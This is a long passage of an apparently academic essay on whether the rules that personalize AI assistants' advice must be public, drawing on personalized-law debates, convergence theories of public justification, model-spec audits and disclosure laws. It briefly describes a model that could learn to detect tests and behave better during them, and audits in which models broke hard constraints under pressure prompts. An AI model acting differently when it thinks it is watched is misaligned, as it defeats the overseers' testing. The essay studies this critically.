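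Endicott and Yeung accept some personalization. They would let a machine judge from someone's driving whether alcohol had impaired her, since a single blood-alcohol limit is too strict for some people and too lenient for others. But they wouldn't let a machine judge whether someone is mature enough to vote, because people should have that right simply as members of the community. Ben-Shahar also thinks personalization is a poor fit for constitutional rights.

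Other critics worry about abuse. Gregory Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, argues that personalized rules would make wrongdoing by lawmakers harder to detect, and that giving people individual commands without explaining the differences threatens the rule of law. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) adds that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to spot. If two neighbors pay different fines under a uniform rule, they have evidence that something has gone wrong, but under a personalized rule they would expect the fines to differ. Dev would have the same trouble spotting a problem if he compared his experience with Ana's.

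Ben-Shahar and Porat claim that personalization can serve any goal a lawmaker has. In *Why Personalized Law?* (2022), Horst Eidenmueller replies that it fits most naturally with welfarism, the view that laws should make people's lives go as well as possible. Either way, somebody has to choose the goal. Klass observes that legislators would have to state a law's goals and how much each one counts before handing the work to programmers, and doubts that they could know this in advance. If they could, the law's aims would be more public than they usually are. The developer of Dev's assistant would similarly have to say whether it tailors advice to keep him solvent, to please him or to keep him subscribed.

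The case for uniformity is much weaker for an AI assistant than for law. Ben-Shahar asks why law shouldn't be personalized when medicine and education are, and Endicott answers that law does not treat, teach or nurture anyone but orders a community, which often requires people to act alike. An assistant does teach people, and its advice is a little like treatment. Nobody loses anything if it explains compound interest to Ana with a formula and to Ben with a story. Endicott's objection to unexplained commands still applies, though, and a doctor who tailors a treatment can say which facts about the patient led her to choose it.

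### What a public schema would need

If the developer needed Dev's agreement before tailoring his advice, as in Rawls's test of an imagined agreement, Dev would ask which facts about him counted and where the developer got them. He would want to understand, at least roughly, what difference each fact made and why, and to be able to work out what the rule meant in his own case. He would also want some idea of how the rule treated other people, so that he could tell whether he was giving up something they got to keep.

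A public schema therefore needs known inputs, an understandable mapping from inputs to behavior, and enough information for each person to work out how the AI will treat him and roughly how it will treat others. Dev can do this without Ana's records if he knows that someone with a steady income who shows no sign of distress would hear about the same loan with fewer warnings. The knowledge can also be imprecise. Most people couldn't calculate their income tax to the dollar, but they know that it goes up with their income.

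Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built a system for giving advice that comes fairly close to such a schema. A person fills in a questionnaire of 57 items, which yields a score *uᵥ* for each of 19 values, such as security or tradition. The score is positive if the value matters more to her than her own average and negative if it matters less. When she asks a question, a language model rates each value's relevance to it, *rᵥ*, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers,

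*sᵥ* = *uᵥ* × *rᵥ*,

and tells the assistant to favor the two values with the highest results. It also tells the assistant to give less weight to relevant values that she ranks low.

Suppose a woman asks whether to borrow money for a car so that she can take a job in another city. She has scored 1.2 for security, 0.8 for tradition and 0.3 for independence. The model rates security and independence as fully relevant and tradition as half relevant, which lowers tradition to 0.4 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The assistant emphasizes security and tradition. She can check the arithmetic and see that someone who cared more about independence would have heard more about the job.

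People's profiles vary widely, but the system chooses from only 171 pairs of values to favor. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested it with 152 profiles from a survey of Americans. Its answers matched people's priorities better than answers from a model given their full profiles or a model given only demographic facts such as age and political affiliation. This is encouraging because the system was also easier to explain than the model given full profiles.

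But the arithmetic doesn't explain everything. One language model determines which values the question involves, and another turns "favor security" into advice. The system also worked best when the researchers changed the assistant's internal workings as well as its instructions, and the internal changes are much harder to describe to a user than a pair of values.

### Settings people choose and settings systems infer

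Chloe already has much of the knowledge that a public schema should provide. She can check the answers she gets, and she can guess that people who didn't ask for the ban will hear about ordinary loans. She doesn't control every detail. For example, the assistant might treat a late fee as interest when she wouldn't, but she knows which setting to question.

Endicott and Yeung argue that choosing matters even when a system guesses correctly. They reject Porat and Lior Strahilevitz's suggestion that when somebody dies without a will, the law could infer from her online activity who she would have wanted to inherit her property. A person who makes a will acts and takes responsibility for the result, and the law gives effect to her act whatever her private preferences were. Likewise, if a machine sends your uncle the present that you would have wanted to send, he has no reason to thank you. Endicott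 and Yeung do not object to a machine that drafts a will for a person to sign, change or ignore.

Advice isn't a legal act, and an assistant takes nothing important away from Ana by guessing that she likes short answers. Still, the argument shows a difference between Chloe and Dev, even if the advice suits them equally well. Chloe's advice follows from something she did, while Dev's follows from what a system concluded about him. The example of the draft will suggests that the assistant should ask Dev whether he wants it to be more careful about debt. If he agrees, the setting becomes his own choice. The question might embarrass him, and someone in real trouble might say no, so the assistant should ask tactfully and act without asking only when the danger is serious.

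ChatGPT has both custom instructions, which users write, and memory, which can draw on past chats, files and connected email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that memory used to work like a list of notes, mostly things people had told it to remember. A newer version selects in the background what to keep, including things it has inferred, and revises them over time.

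Even the older kind of memory may have depended less on users' requests than that description suggests. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without being asked. About half of the memories contained psychological insights about the user, and 84 percent were directly grounded in what the user had provided. The sample is small, but the result shows that "chosen" and "inferred" don't cover every case. A man who wants help with a letter may tell an assistant that he is getting divorced, without choosing to have this affect the financial advice he gets a month later.

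ChatGPT users can correct or delete memories, turn memory off, or start a temporary chat without personalization. A list below some answers shows which past chats or files contributed. OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor and that the summary of a user's memories may leave out details. Even with memory off, the system may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. These tools give users a decent, though incomplete, view of the inputs, but much less information about how a given memory affects an answer.

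ChatGPT's age prediction is closer to Dev's case, because the system acts on an inference to protect someone. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it uses signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and the age of her account. If it predicts that she may be under 18, it turns on protections that restrict content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. When this moves someone out of the adult version, OpenAI emails her and shows her a prompt. She can see her age category in the settings, and an adult can remove the restrictions by verifying her age with a selfie or an identity document.

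Under this schema, the system first uses the signals to predict the user's age category, then uses the category to decide how to treat the user. OpenAI describes the treatment in some detail and tells users their category, but for the prediction it gives only examples of signals, without their weights or the threshold. It has good reason to withhold these, since teenagers could use them to pass as adults. An adult misclassified as a minor doesn't need them if she can correct the mistake. That works for age because a document can settle it, but no document could settle whether Dev is vulnerable, so his developer would have to explain its inference or let him overrule it.

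Even a list of inputs can mislead people about the result. *Our approach to age prediction*, from OpenAI, lists a user's stated age as one of the signals. But in tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testing lasted many days, though perhaps not long enough for slower signals to build up. A parent could not have learned from OpenAI's list that an account might stay on the adult version after a child stated their age.

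### Personalized alignment and its limits

So far the tailoring has started with a single model that everyone shares. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Cristina Gârbacea (2026) proposes changing how developers train the model itself. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. If 60 percent prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful qualifications, the assistant learns to be direct with everyone. Someone who is also in the minority on length, formality and detail gets an assistant that suits her badly in all four respects.

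Gârbacea cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this kind of training, but the conclusion that averaging involves a choice of values seems right without it. Gârbacea also reports that personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 percent on a standard set of personalization tasks. This is evidence that personalization helps models suit individuals, but not that those individuals would accept the rules that produced the results.

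How much of a personalized model could be public depends on the technique. Some systems write down a person's preferences in ordinary sentences and give them to the model along with her question, so she could read the sentences and correct them. Others represent her by a string of numbers or adjust part of the model for her, and she couldn't learn anything by looking at the numbers. Gârbacea expects a mixture to work best, with text for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. This mixture is a problem for publicity because the settings that affected a person longest would be the hardest for her to inspect.

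Gârbacea would keep universal safety constraints that no personal preference could override. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had already proposed something similar in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). In their framework, national and international rules set the outer limits, organizations add restrictions, and individuals tailor the model within what remains. Everyone could know the outer limits while each person's preferences stayed private. This division is sensible, but Dev can learn from the limits only what the assistant will never do to him. An assistant could encourage him to borrow or talk him out of it without breaking any safety rule.

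Gabriel and Keeling's approach would give him a reason for the treatment as well as a limit on it. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they argue that developers should align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, meet a standard of public justification and respond to differences in context. They reject the idea that AI should simply follow its users' intentions, and also the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both leave too many cases undecided, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

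A fair process might, for example, produce the principle that an assistant should give stronger warnings when a financial mistake would be hard to recover from. Ana and Dev could both understand the reason for this principle, even though it would treat them differently. The principle and the process that chose it could be public, but Dev would still need to know how the assistant decides that he couldn't recover from a mistake. If the process produced a vaguer principle, such as "give each person the advice that suits him", the rewriting problem would return, because a company could present almost any list of private rules as an application of it. People choosing principles fairly would therefore have good reason to settle which facts may count before a company applies the principles.

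### People who never chose the settings

Gabriel and Keeling want to justify AI to everyone it affects, including many people who don't use it. Suppose Chloe's husband doesn't share her faith but pays for half of the car. If she follows the assistant's advice and picks a more expensive interest-free arrangement, her setting costs him money. Gârbacea claims that personalization can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is plausible for the tone of an answer, but it doesn't hold for all advice.

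*Whose Norms?* (Angana Borah, Isabelle Augenstein and Rada Mihalcea, 2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between a person's preferences and the customs of the people around her. In one example, a user who values honesty asks whether to correct a coworker in public, where people expect indirect feedback. The models had to choose between the preference and the custom. Models from the Llama and GPT families chose the preference most often, while Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people would rather have ignored it. The advice a user gets about her coworker may therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

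The country in the scenario changed the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The coworker's nationality can therefore be an input to a schema that he has never seen. Most of the models were small, and a real assistant could suggest a compromise, such as a quiet word after the meeting, so the results don't show what a leading assistant would say. But when Borah and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, some had become more willing to favor personal preferences and others less. Developers' training decisions affect how much weight a model gives to other people, whether or not they intend it.

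Outsiders have no general right to see a user's settings. The coworker has no claim to know what the user has told her assistant about her health or religion, but he does have a claim to know what the assistant won't do under any user's settings, such as help her deceive him. Chloe's assistant could respect both her faith and her husband's interests by recommending the interest-free arrangement and pointing out how much more it would cost them both. The couple would then decide.

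Tailoring can also make it harder for people to decide things together. If Chloe and her husband separately ask whether they can afford the car, and the system infers that only one of them is anxious about money, they may get different answers and blame each other. Sandra Mayson, another commentator on Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, suggests that personalized law could deprive people of the communal experience of following shared rules. This loss is small for most advice, because getting the same explanation of compound interest makes few people feel united. But a couple planning a purchase needs to start from the same facts, so the assistant should give both of them the same figures and the same test of what they can afford, even if it adapts its tone to each of them.

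## Whether people can learn and check the rules applied to them

A couple who compare their answers can at least notice that an assistant has told them different things. Dev has nobody to compare answers with, so what he can learn about how the assistant treats him depends on how well its rules meet the tests of determinacy, accessibility and verification. Researchers have studied determinacy and verification for whole specifications, but they have much less evidence on what users know about their own treatment.

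### How much a specification settles

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec for contradictions. They divided the text into 405 rules and grouped those that governed similar behavior at the same level of the chain of command. A language model then searched each group for pairs of rules where no single answer could satisfy both. For each pair, it had to describe a situation where both rules applied and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It found 13 candidate contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

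One of the five concerns hidden rules. The Spec requires the assistant to follow local law and to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, but a local law could require the omission and forbid any mention of it.

Five contradictions among 405 rules is not many. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and has since reorganized the document. But the method detects only rules that directly contradict each other. It would miss a vague word such as "vulnerable", because an answer can always satisfy some interpretation of it.

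Vagueness seems to be the bigger problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50 percent. The researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the full text of an earlier Model Spec and asked whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two of these graders agreed about 70 percent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than chance and 1 means they always agree. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

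Zhang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models. Most of the graders faulted all five answers in 9.7 percent of the cases where the answers differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of the cases where they differed least. If five quite different answers all fail, the text may not allow a good one, and the researchers did find principles that contradicted each other in such cases. They had built the requests to be difficult, so graders would probably agree more often about ordinary ones, but advice to someone who might be in financial trouble is closer to the difficult kind.

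High agreement wouldn't prove that a text is clear, either. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), a study of software specifications, notes that programmers may build the same thing out of shared industry habit, even if the specification never settled the question. It therefore calls for a control group that works without the specification. Three graders could likewise agree that Dev needs gentle handling because they learned from similar data, and their agreement would give him little information about the developer's rule.

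### How far models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) holds developers to a deliberately low standard, testing whether a company's model satisfies the company's own published guidelines when another of its models does the grading. Anthropic's models complied in 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. The Google figure is the least informative because it rests on rules from 2022 for a research system called Sparrow. The researchers chose test prompts to draw out a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use.

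Some of the failures were caused by the wording of the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told the assistant to offer a disclaimer and generic advice, so the graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A user who had read that rule would have known what it required but had a poor idea of how a sensible assistant would act.

A later audit, reported by Rhodes and Singer (2026) in *BMMS*, used stricter tests, with four prompts per rule ranging from a plain request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o broke 70.7 percent of the Model Spec's hard constraints at least once. Of two Claude models tested against Anthropic's constitution, one broke none of the hard constraints and the other broke 9.1 percent.

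The contrast is less damning than it looks. GPT-4o came out sixteen months before the edition of the Spec used in the test, and every model did better on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. The test also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which makes violations look more common. But GPT-5.5, which came out after that edition, still broke 31.7 percent of the hard constraints in a smaller comparison, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

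Rhodes and Singer then changed the grader. One model's overall score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. An audit like this can therefore help a bank choose between two models, but the bank's customers can't learn from it how often the chosen model will break its rules.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own test suite, whose prompts outsiders can use. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asks developers to go further. Chan wants them to report results for every behavior in the specification, keep measuring after release, and publish a record of serious violations. But Chan also warns that a company that has to publish its scores may write vaguer rules or leave out rules its models have difficulty following.

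None of these audits compared how one model treats different users, and Chan lists the effect of personalization among the open questions.

### What people notice about personalization

The best evidence on users' awareness comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes. The 992 people in the final analysis each talked to a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their conversations covered set topics about relationships, such as personal boundaries or how to repair a strained friendship.

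The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the model. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Everyone had filled in a long questionnaire beforehand about their life, personality and habits, and the survey version received a profile based on the person's answers.

After each session, participants rated things like how close they felt to the model, how useful it was and whether they would follow its advice. Before and after the five days, they reported how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, a friend or an expert for advice. At the end, they took a test of whether they would accept impossible suggestions from the model and rated how much it seemed to know about them.

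Most of the changes came from repeated use. Over the week, all three groups came to feel closer to the model and to think it more competent. Personalization had no measurable effect on either change, and it did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions or regret what they had shared.

After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to take the model's advice, by between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation. The memory version had no stored information to use that day, so the instruction to personalize may explain part of the gap. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's. By the end, it was also more comfortable than the control group asking human experts for advice.

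On average, people could tell when the model was personalized. Compared with the control group, the memory group rated its model 0.67 standard deviations more personalized, and the survey group rated its model 0.79 standard deviations more personalized. This suggests that people notice when an assistant draws on what they have told it, which is encouraging for accessibility.

But the ratings captured only a general impression, so they don't show whether participants could say which fact had changed which piece of advice, or what the model would have told someone else. The researchers also told the models to use only what people had stated and not to speculate about them. A woman who mentions her divorce on Monday can recognize it in Tuesday's advice, but Dev never said he was vulnerable, so he can't trace the advice he gets back to anything he said. Akbulut and colleagues call inferred personalization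 an important gap for future research.

People may also lose track of how much they have told a system about themselves. Personal disclosures in participants' messages increased fastest in the memory group, yet that group didn't rate its conversations as more intimate. The effect was small, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

### Why one user cannot check a tailored rule

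Dev could ask the assistant why it advised him to wait. The answer might sound sincere and sensible without describing what produced the advice. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* compares the reasoning that language models wrote before giving verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with the justifications they then offered to the reader. For every model that could be compared, the reasoning and the justification relied on different types of argument in at least 20 percent of the dilemmas. A single language model sorted the arguments into types, so some of the mismatches may be sorting errors. Still, an assistant could easily tell Dev, truthfully, that loans are expensive and never mention the hour at which he wrote.

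Dev could instead open a second account, ask the same question at noon and compare the answers. But two answers can differ even when the same rules apply to both. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a test in which 27 models chose between principles, then chose again with the options in a different order. An early Llama 3 model picked the same principle only 50 percent of the time, while a Claude Opus model did so 97 percent of the time. If Dev were using a model as inconsistent as the Llama model, he could learn almost nothing from a difference between his two accounts.

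A tester has to ask the same question many times to distinguish tailoring from random variation. Suppose the assistant advises 30 percent of ordinary borrowers to wait, and 60 percent of those it judges vulnerable. The tester could set up two groups of 100 accounts, identical except that the messages from one group sound distressed. She would expect about 30 accounts in one group and 60 in the other to be advised to wait, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But if the true rates were 30 and 35 percent, she would need about 1,400 accounts in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. She would also have to repeat the test for age, religion and every other trait that might matter, alone and in combination.

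Users could pool their real conversations, but they would have to reveal the private facts that might explain why an assistant treats them differently. Test accounts avoid this problem, but they lack the years of stored memories that shape how an assistant treats a real person.

A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran cleaner during them than on the road, and regulators took years to find out. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. Chan expects reliable testing to become harder as models get better at recognizing their situation, and suggests monitoring them after release as a partial remedy.

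A test of the model alone would miss Ben's problem, because the instruction to favor the bank's loans is in the bank's app. Chan suggests that operators might publish their own specifications. These could be more useful to the public than the developer's, since a bank knows which questions its customers ask.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to a company's systems could avoid much of this guesswork by reading the instructions and inferences directly. Both leading developers announced arrangements of this kind in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. It compared them to examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less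 access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR had such access earlier, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It read five passages that the public version leaves out, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where nonpublic evidence affected its conclusions. Readers therefore know when they are taking METR's word, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves.

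The limits on publication are tolerable if the public mainly needs to know that hidden rules stay within published bounds. An evaluator could confirm, without publishing any operator's instructions, that none of them make the assistant misstate prices. Delays are more of a problem, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a report on it appears. Scope matters most, because METR's review covered catastrophic risk from AI that automates research, not how an assistant treats anxious borrowers. To check Dev's rule, an evaluator would need permission to compare users whom the system had classified differently, and a way to do so without exposing their conversations.

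### Pamuk's objection

Even a thorough evaluation would leave Dev relying on people he didn't choose. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, makes this objection to the usual ways of explaining government algorithms. She argues that these methods promise to empower citizens but make them dependent on somebody else.

She first criticizes explanations of what a person could change to get a better result. Suppose a mother learned from a child-protection system that she could keep her child if she moved to a new home. The mother couldn't question the connection between the move and her child's safety, and with so much at stake she would have little choice but to comply, so the explanation would give the agency more power over her private life.

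Full technical transparency creates a different problem by making both officials and citizens depend on experts. Hardly anyone can read the details of a complex model, so experts have to interpret them, often with a simpler model that only approximates the original. These experts tend to come from private companies, sometimes the ones that built the system. They decide what to emphasize and make moral judgments, for instance about what counts as bias.

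Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining why it exists, what it is designed to maximize, how well its makers trained it to do that, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens can debate these questions without knowing statistics. Her proposal resembles the design publicity that Loi and colleagues recommend, but she wants citizens to judge the officials' answers by standards they settle through politics. She criticizes Binns for appealing to standards that no reasonable person could reject, because she thinks this leaves citizens too little to decide.

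In Dev's case, her proposal would require the developer to defend its policy of extra caution, disclose whether it measures success by debts avoided or subscriptions renewed, and report how often it mistakes a night-shift worker for a person in trouble. That information would be more useful to Dev than a list of the model's parameters.

Someone other than Dev still has to establish the error rate. Pamuk's alternative reduces people's dependence on experts without ending it, and she accepts that transparency is useful alongside other checks on experts' power. People also depend on restaurant inspectors, which is acceptable because the inspectors don't work for the restaurants and voters can replace the officials who supervise the inspectors. Embedded evaluators only partly meet the first condition, because the company grants their access, and they don't meet the second. Lazar, who allows the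 public's representatives to receive explanations on its behalf, would presumably also want evaluators who answer to the public.

### What disclosure laws make public

Laws could make companies disclose more than they choose to, but it matters who receives the information. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* contrasts the US Freedom of Information Act with rules that require companies to inform a regulator. Only the Act was meant to help the public take part in government.

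The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a public rule schema. Since February 2024 it has required online platforms to describe, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count for more than others, and any options users have to change those criteria. The largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, undergo yearly independent audits and publish the audit reports. A user can thus learn the general rule, though not her own score. The law was written with feeds and rankings in mind, and these provisions probably don't cover a chatbot's private advice to Dev.

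New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge from retailers. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set her price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." She sees this notice when she has to decide, which few other rules ensure, but she doesn't learn which data the business used or whether they raised the price. The law covers prices, not advice, and exempts many financial institutions, so it wouldn't help Ben.

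California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids false statements about whether they follow their own policies, which gives published commitments some legal force. Since the law's risk provisions concern catastrophes, a developer could comply fully without disclosing that its AI gives some borrowers more cautious advice than others.

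Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Chan, companies that sign its safety chapter must give their specifications to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow rules related to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. That duty probably doesn't extend to other behavior, and the documents go to the regulator, not to users. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying obligations.

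A 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be open about ideological judgments built into them. Vendors can meet the second requirement by disclosing documents such as a system prompt or a specification. Chan notes that later guidance from the Office of Management and Budget also lets agencies ask what a vendor has done that affects factual accuracy. But what a vendor discloses to an agency may not reach the public. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of freedom-of-information requests, but requesters could not get the records of its main shuttle contractor. The Knight Institute essay proposes making openness a condition of procurement contracts, which would be a simple way to make these disclosures public.

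Laws also rarely state how an assistant should behave. Rhodes and Singer found that 68 percent of the rules in developers' specifications were ones an assistant could obey or break in a single response. The figure was 32 percent for AI transparency laws and 25 percent for financial conduct rules, because most legal duties fall on the company. A law can require a developer to publish its rules, but the developer usually still writes them.

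The table compares these measures by what they would do for a tailored rule like Dev's.

| Measure | Determinacy | Accessibility | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Partial, with many hard cases open to different readings | Dev learns the general grounds for different treatment, but not his own classification | Auditors have a text to test against |
| Outside audits of models | Can expose unclear rules | None | Good for ranking models, weak for exact rates, and so far silent on tailoring |
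| Memory and settings pages | Little effect | Show many of the inputs, but not how they change an answer | Each user can check only her own inputs |
| Embedded evaluators | Can report unclear rules | None directly | Potentially strong, within the agreed scope and subject to redaction |
| System-level justification, as Pamuk proposes | Clarifies the system's goals more than single cases | Shows how groups fare, but not how the system classified Dev | Experts must still confirm the factual claims |
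| EU Digital Services Act | Main criteria in plain language | General criteria, plus an option without profiling on the largest platforms | Yearly audits of the largest platforms |
| New York pricing law | One fixed sentence | A buyer learns that her data affected the price, but not how | Weak, since she can't see what others pay |
| California frontier AI law | Covers policies on catastrophic risk | None for tailored advice | The public can compare a developer's reports with its policies |
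| EU code of practice | The AI Office receives the specification | None for users | By the regulator, mainly for systemic risks |
| US procurement rules | Agencies can obtain a specification or system prompt | None unless the agency publishes it | By the agency, mainly on truthfulness and neutrality |

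## What convergence theories can and cannot leave unpublished

A developer that discloses as little as these laws require could say that Dev doesn't need to know more, because if he has good reason to accept the rule about vulnerable users, it is justified to him even if he has never heard of it. Convergence theorists seem well placed to defend this reply, since they already reject the idea that citizens must all share the same justification.

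The argument for dropping publicity has four steps:

1. Public justification requires only that each person subject to a rule have sufficient reason to endorse it.
2. A person can have such a reason without other people knowing it.
3. She can have it without knowing the rule herself.
4. So neither people's reasons nor the rules need to be public.

Convergence theorists don't usually draw this conclusion. They write mostly about laws and moral norms, which people generally know about. But an AI company could take the first two steps from their work and add the third.

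### Sufficient reason and democratic enactment

Step (1) restates the public justification principle. Sylvie Bláhová (2026) defends Gaus's version of it by appealing to moral autonomy. On her reading, resentment and similar attitudes explain how people come to make moral demands of one another, but only a principle of moral autonomy justifies those demands.

Convergence theorists require fairly little for a reason to count as sufficient. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (Schultz-Bergin 2021) gives the example of three friends, one of them vegan, choosing a restaurant. The vegan may have sufficient reason to accept a Chinese restaurant that isn't her first choice, because she would rather eat there than not have dinner with her friends. She has no such reason to accept a restaurant that serves only exotic meats, since she would rather stay home. Likewise, a law is justified to a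 person if she has reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter, even if she can think of a better one.

The word "only" in step (1) leaves out part of the theory. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, the Oxford political theorist Paul Billingham treats public justification as necessary but not sufficient for a law to be legitimate. Convergence theorists generally also require democratic enactment, which selects one law from the several that everyone could accept. Legislatures normally debate laws openly and publish them, so these theorists could leave publicity out of their main principle without inviting secret laws. A bank's instruction to its assistant doesn't go through this process. A company that adopts the principle without requiring enactment therefore gives people less protection than the theory was meant to provide.

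### Reasons that other people don't know

Step (2) is a standard convergence claim. People can each have sufficient reason to accept a law without discussing it or knowing one another's reasons, as in the trade of apples for bananas. Billingham imagines a society deciding whether to provide an income to the long-term unemployed. A follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick might support the income because the unemployed would otherwise be worse off than if nobody had ever claimed property. A follower of Rawls might support it because it helps the worst off, and a Christian because of the biblical command to help the poor.

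Critics say that admitting so many private reasons creates information problems, since nobody can survey them all. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, answers that admitting them is a benefit because it makes public deliberation less important and directs attention to institutional design.

But convergence theorists limit which private reasons count. Gaus and Vallier require a reason to be intelligible to others, and Billingham considers why people can't just take one another's word that they have a good reason. Suppose a woman accepts a law because she believes the sun orbits the earth. Her fellow citizens can't honestly tell her that this belief justifies the law to her, because she could easily find out that it is false. If they can't follow her reasoning at all, Billingham thinks relying on her word would still fail to treat her as someone whom others shouldn't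 coerce lightly.

Intelligibility requires that other people be able to understand a reason, but they need not have heard it, so step (2) holds. The Christian's reason for supporting the unemployed counts even if she keeps it to herself, because an atheist who heard it could see why it matters to her. But anyone who claims that a rule is justified to everyone needs some idea of what people's reasons are. A developer can't just assume that each of its users has a reason to accept the rule.

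One can accept step (2) and still keep a publicity condition, as Gaus did. On pages 296 and 297 of *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he offers a standard of "weak" publicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as less demanding than Rawls's. The same entry reports that both consensus and convergence theorists want citizens to know when laws are justified to everyone. Vallier has his own reason to care about publicity. His later books base public justification on social trust, which grows when people see one another complying with the same norms, and people can't see this without knowing the norms.

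### Having reason to endorse an unknown rule

Step (3) is the contested one, though it is clearly true in some cases. Surgical teams count their sponges before closing a wound to make sure they haven't left one inside. A patient who has never heard of this rule still has an excellent reason to endorse it, because she wants to recover and the count makes that more likely.

Convergence theorists can explain this through what Gaus called open justification. A rule is openly justified to a person if she would come to endorse it from her own beliefs and values, given adequate information and no obvious errors in her reasoning. The patient already values her health, so she needs only to learn what the count is for to endorse the rule.

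Yet step (3) is harder to defend on the convergence account of reasons than on the philosopher Steven Wall's. Wall holds that everyone in the same circumstances has the same reasons, those a fully informed and rational person would recognize, regardless of what they actually know. Billingham rejects this view because it justifies a law to an imaginary person whose beliefs may be very different from those of the person who has to live under it. Gaus, too, was concerned with the reasons a person has access to. If a company has deliberately kept a rule from Ben, it is at least awkward to say that he has access to a reason for endorsing it.

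Gaus's principle about moral demands also counts against step (3), because it requires people to have sufficient reason to internalize the rule behind a demand, or adopt it as their own. A person may have reason to internalize a rule she hasn't heard of, but she can't do so until she learns what it is. A secret moral rule therefore couldn't serve Gaus's purpose.

This is a good reply for moral norms and for most laws, which work by getting people to follow them. It has less force against an assistant's rules, because Ben and Dev don't have to follow them. Kogelmann's account of publicity in law has the same limit. He argues that officials should hold people accountable for breaking a law only if those people knew that it regulated their conduct. Since Ben can't break the bank's instruction, this principle doesn't protect him from it.

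### What an informed customer would accept

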